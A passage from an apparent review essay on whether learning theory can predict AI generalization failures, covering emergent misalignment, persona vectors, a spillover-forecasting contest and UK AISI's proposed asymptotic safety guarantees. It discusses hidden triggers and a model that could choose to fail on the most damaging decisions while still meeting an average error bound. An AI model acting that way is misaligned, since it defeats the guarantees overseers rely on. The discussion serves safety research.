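Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident. Experts surveyed before publication did not anticipate it, and none of the theories in the earlier sections had predicted it. The one-step formula allows for such an effect if secretly writing flawed code and giving malicious advice have similar gradients in the original model. Where fine-tuning is nearly linear, researchers could in principle compute these similarities and add up their effects before training. The unknown target would not be a problem, since people can recognize malicious advice without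 a reference answer. But researchers would have had to think of comparing code with advice about ordinary life, and the formula would not have led them to that comparison.

According to later explanations, a model learns many kinds of character from its training text, and fine-tuning can strengthen a malicious one. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues used a similar idea to predict how fine-tuning would change a model's traits. They recorded the model's internal values when it displayed a trait and when it didn't, and took the difference as the trait's direction. They then measured how much further the responses in a training set lay along that direction than the model's own responses to the same prompts. A larger difference predicted a larger change in the trait after fine-tuning. This is a usable group prediction because it comes before training and needs no labels for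 the model's future answers, but it covers only traits that someone has chosen to look for.

*Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a contest in late 2026 that tested how well people can forecast such side effects in general. The organizers fine-tuned models to have more or less of each of 24 propensities, then measured how all 24 changed. Before the organizers released the results, entrants could upload predictions or write down a theory of how such changes spread, which the language model Claude turned into predictions. The organizers scored entries by the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes. A random forecast scores about zero, and noise in the measurements limited the best possible score to about 0.85.

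| Entry | Score with blank predictions counted as zero change | Score with blanks left out |
|---|---|---|
| Quine, the best outside entry | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| A theory based on human psychology | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The two lowest entries | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Quine left 672 predictions blank, so its rank depends on how one treats them. All 16 entries did better than chance, which is evidence that the side effects follow some pattern people partly understand. But a score of 0.3 is low. If the changes were normally distributed, a forecast with that score would put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing and about 83% for the best possible forecast. An analogy with human psychology matched or beat nearly everything else. Someone planning a fine-tuning run could use these forecasts to decide what to test first, but they would not be a good reason to skip a test.

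### Would a theory of averages help?

UK AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* describes most accounts of language models' failures on unfamiliar inputs as "post-hoc stories", such as the claim that a model "latched onto a brittle shortcut". One of its examples is the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". The agenda calls for quantitative theories that could have predicted such failures, and for the simplest settings in which a given failure is the most probable way for a network to generalize.

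Some results in the earlier sections come close to meeting the second request, notably the minimum-degree solution for unseen combinations and the C-RASP forecasts for longer inputs. But the criticism seems right for large language models, because a shortcut can explain almost any error after the fact and rules out almost none in advance.

AISI nevertheless expects theory to contribute to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Its alignment team is pessimistic about the alternatives, because experiments on current models may be too weak as evidence about much stronger ones, and full formal verification may be too hard. The team therefore works on "asymptotic guarantees", proofs that a training method will give a system a certain property given enough data, computing power and human oversight. One such training method is debate, in which AI systems argue over an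 answer and training rewards the arguments that hold up.

These guarantees would still allow a small share ε of failures. If ε is 0.001, a system that makes a million decisions may fail in 1,000 of them. Learning theory normally treats those failures as random draws from the distribution of inputs, in which case few would fall on the most important decisions. UK AISI points out that a sufficiently advanced model might be able to choose when to fail. The 1,000 failures could then fall on the decisions where failure does the most damage, and the average error would still meet the guarantee.

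Combining many outputs so that no single one determines the result partly solves the problem, but only some tasks allow this. A bound on the uniform error would remove the problem, but would require the enormous resources described in the section on theorems. The guarantees also assume that training comes close to the best possible result. According to AISI, researchers can prove this with learning theory only for convex problems, where every local minimum is a global one, and training a neural network is not a convex problem.

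Simon and colleagues, who expect a "mechanics" of learning that predicts averages, see a different way for theory to improve safety. They argue that governments will probably need to regulate AI in some form, and that a technology is hard to regulate if nobody can describe it clearly. A theory could identify the quantities worth measuring and reporting. It could also support mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network's internal parts do. They compare their theory to physics and interpretability to biology. They don't expect the theory to describe everything and accept that it will fail in small or specially constructed cases.

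This would be valuable, but auditing means examining one particular model for faults, and a theory of coarse averages describes what a training procedure usually produces. A hidden trigger or dangerous behavior in one model may hardly affect any average. Auditors also need the most help with special cases, because an attacker can construct one on purpose. Simon and colleagues leave the internal workings of particular networks largely to interpretability, so their theory would help auditors only to the extent that it improves interpretability tools.

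Practical results give limited support to either side. Simon and colleagues cite scaling laws, which developers use to divide their computing budget, and rules for transferring training settings from small models to large ones. Both save a great deal of money. However, developers can find scaling laws by measurement alone, and researchers can derive much of the advice on settings from toy models, so these successes don't show that a deep theory is necessary. They also concern how efficiently models train, which is easier to predict than how models behave on unfamiliar inputs.

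A theory of the data seems to be missing. The experiment with random labels showed that no theory of the network alone can predict where it will fail. For kernel methods on small images, simple statistics of the pixels and labels were enough to predict the average error. Emergent misalignment depended on what a set of coding examples implied about the character of the assistant who wrote them, which is much harder to express as a statistic.

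The spillover contest suggests a fair way to test progress. A theory whose predictions were made before anyone saw the results and scored near 0.85 would be an advance over explanations given afterwards, though it would still predict only averages. Evaluators could then concentrate their tests on the changes it predicted, and keep some tests for changes it predicted to be unlikely.
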